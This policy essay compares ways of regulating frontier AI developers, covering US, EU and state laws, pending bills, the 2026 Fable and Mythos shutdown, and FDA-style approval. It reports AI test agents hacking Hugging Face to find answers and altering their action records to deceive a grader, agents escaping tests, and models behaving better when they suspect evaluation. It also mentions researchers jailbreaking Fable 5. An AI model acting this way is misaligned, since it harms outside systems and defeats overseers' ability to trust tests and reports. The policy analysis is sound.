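"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" concluded that oversight has to cover development, release and the period afterwards. This oversight would need safety standards, a way for regulators to see what companies are doing, and a means of enforcement, which could include licensing. At a minimum, developers should assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, base the decision to release it on the results, and repeat the assessment when new information appears.

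Some of the dangers attributed to frontier models don't fall within any sector. A medicines regulator controls what companies sell to patients, but has no role when someone tries to make a pathogen in secret. A person planning a mass killing won't apply for authorisation, and criminal law may come too late to help the victims. The company whose model that person consults may be the only law-abiding party able to notice the plan and refuse to help.

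A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. Developers use new models for their own coding and research, where the models may have access to valuable systems and there are no outside customers to complain about problems.

Another argument for regulating developers is that it is more efficient. The UK government gave the example of a biased model that causes discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment because companies in both sectors use it. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on a flawed model, and each spends £50,000 looking for the flaw. Together they spend £100 million, while the developer might find it for £1 million and fix it for everyone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worries that if regulators can't impose rules on developers, the burden will fall on smaller companies.

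The saving applies only to flaws that all the products share. A developer can't check whether a hospital's staff will misread a warning, or whether a bank has connected the model to out-of-date records. Anderljung and colleagues see rules on developers as one part of a wider policy. They leave specialised tools, even very dangerous ones, to other rules. They describe researchers asking a drug-discovery program for poisons and getting more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

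Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy requirements would crush new companies while Anthropic and other established developers could easily afford them. This is a good reason to examine who would pay to comply with a rule and who would escape it, but it doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary.

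### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think both sides have chosen the wrong target. They would regulate the companies at the frontier, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. Their illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that the United States had five to ten frontier developers.

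Their main reason is that some dangers come from the company rather than any one model. A careless developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a highly capable agent might know nothing about making biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. A regulator that examined each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

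Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and again before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. If the rules applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for such abilities. The economic models of product testing described earlier predict the same behaviour when a company can only lose by discovering harm.

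A company could try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few firms are involved.

A harder objection is that spending doesn't measure danger. If powerful models become cheap to build, a company spending $50 million could create a serious risk and have no obligations under the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might then cover too little, and say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special oversight, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

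Their proposal also leaves open how strict the rules should be, from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive. The high spending threshold addresses part of the complaint about established companies, since it would exempt most start-ups.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the idea. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its June 2026 framework would cover only developers that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Because of the model-size test, a developer that spent heavily on small but very capable models could escape the framework, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

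### Four test cases

The table shows when each kind of rule could first help, if lawmakers designed it well, and who would have the necessary information.

| Case | Rule on uses | Rule on developers | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Before an employer starts using it | When the developer supplies the underlying model | The employer and the tool's seller |
| A chatbot recommends a wrong dose | Before sale, if the company sells it as a medical product | Before the model's release | The company running the chatbot |
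| A model helps with a cyberattack | Usually after the attack, through criminal law | Before release, through tests and limits on access | The developer, and later the victim |
| An unreleased model misbehaves inside the company | After it harms an outsider, if at all | During training or internal testing | Almost only the developer |

The UK government described a hypothetical case much like the first one. An accountancy firm buys recruitment software from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The software rejects a well-qualified applicant, and an investigation finds that it discriminates. The accountancy firm would usually be legally responsible, although it may be the least able of the three to correct the fault.

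Ms Smith knows only that she was rejected. If the software shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, only someone with all the results can see the pattern. A rule on uses could require employers to check those results and software suppliers to help them. Rules that target catastrophic risk wouldn't help her, and a $1 billion spending threshold would exclude a small software company.

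Rules on hiring can also go too far. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to have a risk management plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Legal protection against a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose depends largely on what the company sells it as. If the company sells it as a medical device, a regulator can ask for clinical evidence first. Britain's medicines regulator can also order an unsafe device off the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. But a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device, so a patient who gets a wrong dose from one may have only consumer law or a lawsuit to rely on afterwards.

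The developer could spot a problem that no doctor would see. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines each day and recommends a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 answers. That makes ten dangerous answers a day, probably in ten different places. The developer could find the pattern in its records and correct the model for everyone, but a law limited to catastrophes wouldn't require it to look. A better rule would require operators of widely used chatbots to monitor medical answers and report serious errors to the health regulator. This would be a rule on a use, even when the model's developer has to comply with it.

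Cyberattacks are harder to deal with through rules on uses, because the attacker may be unknown. In November 2026, Andy Burnham told MPs that the government was treating an attack on Britain's welfare department as AI-enabled, but investigators had not established who was responsible, so there was nobody to prosecute. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* also reported that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Sector rules can make hospitals and banks repair their systems faster, which would limit the damage whoever the attacker is.

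A developer can act earlier by testing a model's hacking skills before release, limiting access to the most dangerous ones, and closing the accounts of people who misuse them. But a security engineer and a criminal may both ask the model to find flaws in the same program. Anderljung and colleagues note that this skill could help defenders more than attackers if defenders find and repair the flaws first. Refusing every such request would make defenders' work harder, so giving trusted defenders early access is a better rule.

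The last case has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model's ability to exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative, the AI agents in the test communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, then worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. They also altered the records of their actions to deceive the automated grader. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents with their own models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

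This case involved no product or customer, so no sector regulator had a reason to be involved beforehand. Laws against hacking generally depend on what a person intended, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A rule that applied only when OpenAI released the model would also have come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach fits this case best because the failure involved the company's test environment and monitoring as well as its model.

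Such a rule needs a reliable source of information, since a victim who knows about a break-in may not know that an AI was responsible. The EU requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the scope of the duty is legally uncertain. OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. Lorica, who generally prefers to rely on existing laws, sees some merit in requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had passed. If the company does both, a regulator learns only what the company chooses to tell it. Outside evaluators with a legal right of access would be a better source.

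### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission, and some developers publish them for download. With published weights, a hospital, for example, can keep patients' data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work and often pay less.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's control. The company can't see what people do with their copies, close a criminal's account or recall the model, and users may be able to train the safeguards out of it. A rule on developers therefore has only one good opportunity to work, before release. A check at that point matters most when nobody can undo a mistake, and publishing a dangerous model could be such a mistake.

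One country can't easily impose that check on the rest of the world. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more downloadable models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report, which estimated that such models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the same gap applies to dangerous abilities, an ability that American developers restrict in January could be freely available by May. Four months might be enough to repair many software flaws, but it is too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

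Rules on uses work well for lawful users of open models. A company that turns a downloaded model into a diagnostic tool needs the same authorisation as any other company. Criminals are a bigger problem with open models than with closed ones, because no developer is watching for misuse. Governments could restrict who may possess a sufficiently dangerous model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

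Commercial interests on both sides complicate the choice. In July 2026, more than a hundred technology companies asked the US government not to restrict downloadable models, according to *The Rules Always Arrive Late* (2026), a blog post by the AI company Seekr. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people's concerns about AI safety are genuine, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

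A narrow rule would be easier to justify than a ban. It could require outside testing before release, but only for models likely to give more help with biological weapons or cyberattacks than models already available to download. Most open models would be exempt. The rule would still need the cooperation of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Burnham hopes to reach an international agreement on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Among other safeguards, he has proposed that people should be able to identify problems with an AI system and intervene, which nobody can do for every copy of a downloaded model.

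## What do frontier rules require, and what do they delay?

The frontier laws in force in 2026 mostly require companies to publish information and report accidents, and they let companies release models without first getting permission. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a release. The clearest delay so far came from a US export control order rather than a frontier law. The order led Anthropic to take two models offline for almost three weeks in June.

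### Disclosure

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks (with redactions if necessary), assess their models and reduce the dangers they find. RAISE gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois also requires outside audits. CSIS reports that legislators in New York and California considered a similar requirement but removed it before the bills became law.

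The companies write these plans themselves, so a developer can comply by following a weak plan. The reporting duties also have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, though they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer. If an AI agent broke out of a test without injuring anyone, the company might not have to report it.

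None of the three laws includes a waiting period. Companies can prepare their reports while engineers are still testing the model, so the delay should be small.

### Testing without a veto

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. The White House then considered requiring a government review of such models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow their release only after they had "been proven safe".

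The executive order of 2 June was much milder. It lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, but doesn't require it. Taking part could delay a release by a month if the company finishes its model and then waits, but testing early causes little delay.

OpenAI proposed a compulsory version the same month. Companies would have to submit models for evaluation before release, but the government couldn't block a model that did badly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this requirement would be limited by how well CAISI, the federal testing centre, could keep up with releases. It adds that the other duties would have to be backed by liability for severe harm, which OpenAI's blueprint states only as a general principle.

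The testing workload looks manageable. If five companies each released a model every two months, and each test occupied one team for 30 days, CAISI would need two and a half teams on average, plus spare capacity for months when several models arrive together.

### Supervision in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but they must consider harms that include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

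It is less clear how far the Commission's powers reach inside a company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out and hacked other systems, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). But the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise during development, and that duty would mean little if every internal test were exempt. A broad exemption would spare ordinary experiments from paperwork, but it would also prevent the Commission from overseeing the most dangerous ones.

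### The power to block a model

Four proposals in Congress would give the federal government power over individual models. None has become law.

| Proposal | Who checks | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | In an emergency, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release, by withholding approval |
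| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company reports incidents | After consulting other officials, by ordering a slowdown or shutdown |

The FRONTIER Act would not interfere with most releases. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, which describes the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

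The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier that could access their records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Medical benefits could therefore count in a model's favour.

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November lets states keep stronger laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the outline also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors by themselves.

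Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would cause the most routine delay because it would require approval for every model it covers, even those that turn out to be safe. The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. The bill would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

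The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

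Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. The Next Web reported that the draft would require the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it might delay urgent action while a judge worked to understand the danger.

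### Limits on pace

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a proposal under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the proposal also includes risk assessments before training or internal use, independent evaluators working inside companies, and government authority to block unsafe models.

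The wait would matter more if AI made development much faster. Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of models and can't start the next until the wait ends. A 90-day wait would cut its pace from about two generations a year to 1.35. If AI reduced the building time to one month, the same wait would cut the pace from twelve generations a year to three. Even if building took no time, the company could produce only about four a year. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

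This kind of limit applies to building the next model, so it needn't delay a drug company's access to a finished one. The company would lose time later, when the next model arrived behind schedule. Amodei said Anthropic had already voluntarily postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Other politicians want stricter rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Amodei's outline would not impose. In California, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and issue emergency shutdown orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

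### Which companies do the thresholds catch?

The thresholds are easier to compare in dollars. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the US threshold, would cost about $140 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at a training cost of $100 million, which would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations at the same rental price.

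As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations catches smaller companies, while a fixed amount of money lets larger training runs through.

Laws also use revenue and spending to decide who has the heavier duties. The July FRONTIER Act has three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports and disclose incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit.
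- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a verifier.

The next table shows how the rules would apply to four hypothetical companies. All four operate in California, and all but the research lab sell their models in Europe.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | July FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer: 10^27 operations, $20 billion revenue, $30 billion spent over three years | Heavier duties | All duties | Top tier | Covered if the system earned $500 million the year before |
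| Research lab with no product: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $6 billion spent | Mainly once it offers the model in Europe | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Start-up: 3 × 10^25 operations, $100 million revenue, $500 million spent | Heavier duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient developer: 5 × 10^24 operations, $600 million revenue, $900 million spent | Heavier duties only if the Commission designates its model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

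A research lab could build one of the world's most capable models and still escape audits under the FRONTIER Act because it has no revenue. Anthropic's June framework would cover the lab if its research budget exceeded $1 billion a year. Developers that train capable models at low cost are harder to cover. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't respond if dangerous models became cheap to train. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is more useful in that case.

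A new system has no earnings from the previous year, so the revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act could exempt it during its first months on sale unless officials treated it as a continuation of an older system.

Few biotechnology companies train models anywhere near these thresholds. But some adapt downloadable models, and the July FRONTIER Act counts the original training toward the threshold, along with any substantial modification. Congress would need to clarify that a small adaptation doesn't make a drug company a frontier developer.

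### The withdrawal of Claude Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two models without any of these bills. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was meant to bring Mythos's abilities to the public. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter containing the directive gave no details of the security concern.

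Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government had reviewed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. If so, the shutdown did little to stop attackers from finding those flaws. But Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the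 result.

On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

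Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government more access to models before release. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of evading safeguards. A shared scale could help companies and officials agree on when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

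OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer, reportedly at the White House's request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the nominally voluntary review had in effect become a licensing system. It objects that nobody knew what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Even the FDA, whose process Cato considers deeply flawed, must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

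The criticism of the government's secrecy is persuasive, since Anthropic had to shut down its models without knowing exactly what was wrong. This case gives less support to Cato's claim that companies face retaliation if they refuse testing, because Anthropic says, in an account Cato cites, that it had worked with officials to test the model before the directive.

The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic written reasons, conditions for lifting the order and a hearing. It might not have brought the models back sooner, because a provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown. The Secretary would also have had to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk from a technique that weaker models could reproduce might not have met that test.

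### What the restrictions cost biomedical users

There appears to be no public count of the laboratories that lost access in June or the experiments that the shutdown delayed. The delay to a typical drug was probably small, since nineteen days is about 0.6% of the 9.3 years that US drugs take from first human testing to reimbursement. A laboratory that could work 80% as fast with an older model would have lost about four days, and perhaps none if it was waiting for patients or test results anyway.

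The loss could have been larger for a team midway through an analysis that only the newest models could do. A permanent restriction can delay work more than a short shutdown. If a safeguard slows early drug design by 10%, an 18-month project takes almost two months longer, and the next project is delayed too.

The directive's focus on nationality could have caused problems even if Anthropic had been able to enforce it exactly. Two researchers working on the same protein in the same laboratory would have had different access if one held a foreign passport. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people using AI. At a research hospital with staff from many countries, those checks could take time and reveal little about what anyone intended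 to do with the model.

### Giving trusted laboratories more access

Tiered access gives most people a model with strong safeguards and lets vetted organisations use a less restricted version. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Its announcement says Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos.

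An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose scientists and others send a model a million questions about biology, of which 100 come from people trying to make a weapon. A classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous questions but also 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the questions it blocks are legitimate.

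If vetted laboratories send 90% of the legitimate questions and can skip the classifier, the number of legitimate questions blocked falls to about 1,000. The classifier still stops as many dangerous questions as before, provided all 100 come from outside those laboratories.

The protection depends on that last assumption. A criminal might steal a researcher's password, or a member of an approved laboratory might misuse the model. The developer could reduce the danger by approving individual users as well as institutions, limiting each project to the tools it needs, and keeping records to check for suspicious patterns. These controls take time too, but a laboratory might go through vetting once instead of losing thousands of separate requests.

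Small laboratories could still be at a disadvantage, because a university team or small start-up may not have the lawyers and security staff that help a large drug company with its application. In June, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 operated or defended US critical infrastructure, so a foreign laboratory working on a neglected disease would have had to wait. A developer could offer a simpler application for lower-risk tools, and a public body could vet researchers who lack an institution with the necessary staff.

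Sending blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, reduces the harm from blocking harmless requests by mistake, because a scientist who asks a harmless question may still get a useful answer. But if the task needs the newer model's abilities, the older model's answer could contain errors that are harder to notice than a refusal.

The figure of more than 99% for Fable 5's classifier is the rate at which it blocks one known attack. It doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate work, and Anthropic's announcements about the model's return included no such rate for biomedical users. The company could ask biologists to review a random sample of blocked requests, then publish the share that were legitimate and how long approved laboratories waited for access.

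## Would drug-style approval work for frontier models?

Full drug-style approval would suit frontier models badly because nobody can yet test a general-purpose model as reliably as a clinical trial tests a medicine. An approval requirement could work better if it covered only a few named dangers and gave the regulator a short deadline. Existing tests are good enough to justify holding back some models that fail them, but passing them doesn't show that a model is safe.

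### What drug approval depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks what made approval work for medicines and whether frontier AI has the same features. Carpenter also led the disputed studies of FDA deadlines. The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing and a regulator's power to refuse approval. Each part strengthens the other, because companies test more carefully when the results decide whether they can sell. Five of the six conditions discussed here draw on this analysis. The other, the need for a testable claim, comes from the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

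A frontier model is harder to define than a medicine. The FDA approves a particular molecule, so it can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. A model changes whenever someone retrains it, and connecting it to new tools can make it more dangerous even if the model itself stays the same, so it is hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product. The FDA's change plans for medical software show that a regulator can approve some updates in advance, but that software has a much narrower job than a frontier model. A rejected model is also more hazardous than a rejected drug, which usually goes unused. A thief could copy the model's weights, or the developer could keep using it.

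A drug company also makes a claim that a trial can prove wrong, such as that a pill clears psoriasis within 16 weeks. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make such claims. This difference has narrowed as proposals have focused on specific dangers. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for compulsory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer could then claim, for example, that its model gives a novice no more help with making a pathogen than a search engine does, and testers could try to disprove it.

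The FDA checks whether a drug is effective as well as safe, and the AI Now Institute wants regulators to ask AI companies for evidence of benefits too. That evidence would help a regulator weigh a model's risks against its benefits. But the case for requiring it before release is weaker than for medicines, because a programmer can often tell whether code written by a model works, while a patient who recovers can't tell whether the pill was responsible.

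Scientists broadly agree that the randomised trial is the right experiment for testing medicines. The FDA also knows when a trial is happening, because the company needs permission to start it and hospitals take part. An AI company, by contrast, can test a model in private and keep quiet about a bad result. In red teaming, a common method, people try to make the model misbehave, but the company usually decides what they look for and what counts as a failure. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Before the 2008 crisis, such tests failed to reveal the danger because they didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A good result can also mislead because a model may behave better when it suspects a test than it does in real use.

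Testing has improved since 2024, and government institutes in the United States and Britain now examine some models before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies still decide, release by release, what access to give. It also finds that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models reach the top scores on existing tests, and results are often published without any indication of how uncertain they are. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticized OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for leaving the measurement methods, and the bodies that would use them, largely undeveloped.

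The risks of drugs are also easier to estimate. Doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and know how to detect it and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Some dangers of AI can't be reliably estimated, and there may be others that no one has thought of. Suppose testers sample 100,000 ordinary conversations with a model and find no dangerous answers. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000, but that would still allow 30,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations. Red teams are more likely to find a failure because they deliberately try to cause one, but they don't learn how often it would happen in normal use.

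This gap has narrowed most for cyberattacks, because testers can let a model attack a practice network and count its successes. They can't run the equivalent experiment with a real pathogen, so they have to use exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks, which could mislead in the same way as surrogate endpoints.

A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, so a Phase 1 trial with 50 volunteers mostly puts only those volunteers at risk. But if someone used a model to make a pathogen, it could infect people who had never used AI. Limiting a model to 50 users therefore limits the harm only if all 50 are trustworthy and the model can't act outside the test. Better testing hasn't removed the risk to outsiders. During OpenAI's test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which wasn't taking part.

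A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug that lacks approval, because doctors won't prescribe it and insurers won't pay for it. It also has to stay on good terms with the FDA, since most of its future profit depends on new drugs. AI companies rely on new products too, but they can profit from an unapproved model by using it to write software or build the next model. They might also release it in another country. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect large training runs through the data centres that host them, though this would get harder if powerful models became cheap to train.

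Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of accepted warning signs for a catastrophe, but they don't consider drug-style approval impossible. The first US drug law, in 1906, let officials act against products already on sale but not block new ones, and the present system took most of a century to develop. Regulators could learn what to test by starting with lighter rules on AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this plan, the first serious failure might be one that society can't recover from.

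### What an approval gate gets companies to do

The main positive lesson the AI Now Institute draws from drug approval is that it makes companies produce evidence. Before the FDA required studies, drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked, and outsiders couldn't find out for them. A regulator has the most influence just before release, when the company badly wants permission to sell. Afterwards, the regulator has to rely more on fines, which large technology companies can treat as a business expense.

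*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute that draws on interviews with 20 experts, adds that a regulator can spread its checks over a product's life. The report examines the FDA's treatment of high-risk medical devices and recommends requiring approval for general-purpose models and for some of the products built on them. Regulators would start with light requirements, mainly to disclose evidence, and tighten them as they learned which tests were useful.

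The two institutes disagree about when approval would work best. The AI Now Institute prefers to apply FDA-style checks to finished products, because nobody can list every harm a general-purpose model might cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries that once a dangerous model has spread, the businesses using it can't contain the problem. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different harms. A hospital regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours, but any check on whether a model can help with biological weapons has to happen before the model is widely available.

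### Staged approval, step by step

A staged system for the most capable models might work like this:

1. Before a large training run, the company tells the regulator how much computing power it will use, what abilities it expects and how it will protect the weights. They agree on the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results, as the FDA and drug companies do for trials.
2. During training, the company tests the model at agreed points. Outside evaluators first check that the test environment is properly isolated. If a dangerous ability appears earlier than expected, training stops until security has caught up.
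3. Before employees use the model for real work, the evaluators run their own tests. The regulator then decides whether to allow internal use and which systems the model may reach. This resembles the FDA's decision to let human trials begin.
4. The company releases the model to a limited group of vetted users for 30 days and reports any problems.
5. By the end of those 30 days, the regulator approves general release, refuses it or sets conditions. It might, for instance, reserve protein-design tools for vetted laboratories. Publishing the weights needs separate permission, because nobody can recall the copies.
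6. After release, the company reports serious incidents and near misses. Small updates follow a plan agreed in advance, but a large gain in ability sends the model back to step 3. The regulator can suspend the model if a serious danger emerges.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed many of these elements, including notice of training runs, small trials in realistic conditions and the power to suspend a model. It placed the main approval step just before general release. The 2026 incidents are a good reason to add earlier checks, since OpenAI's agents escaped while the model was still in testing.

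Each stage would catch different problems. Vetted users might notice that a model gives bad medical advice, but they are unlikely to ask it for help with a weapon, so specialists would have to test for that in steps 2 and 3. Most of the early work would overlap with development, so customers might wait only about 30 days longer. They would wait longer if the model failed a test and the company had to fix the problem.

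### What aviation does differently

Amodei's preferred template for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves an aircraft design, and the manufacturer can then build many aircraft to it. Major changes need further approval. This would suit AI better than drug approval, which is built around a fixed molecule. A regulator could certify a model together with its safeguards and the tools it may use, then review only major changes.

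The FAA also authorises some employees of manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. This eases the regulator's shortage of experts, but those employees work for the company that wants approval. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

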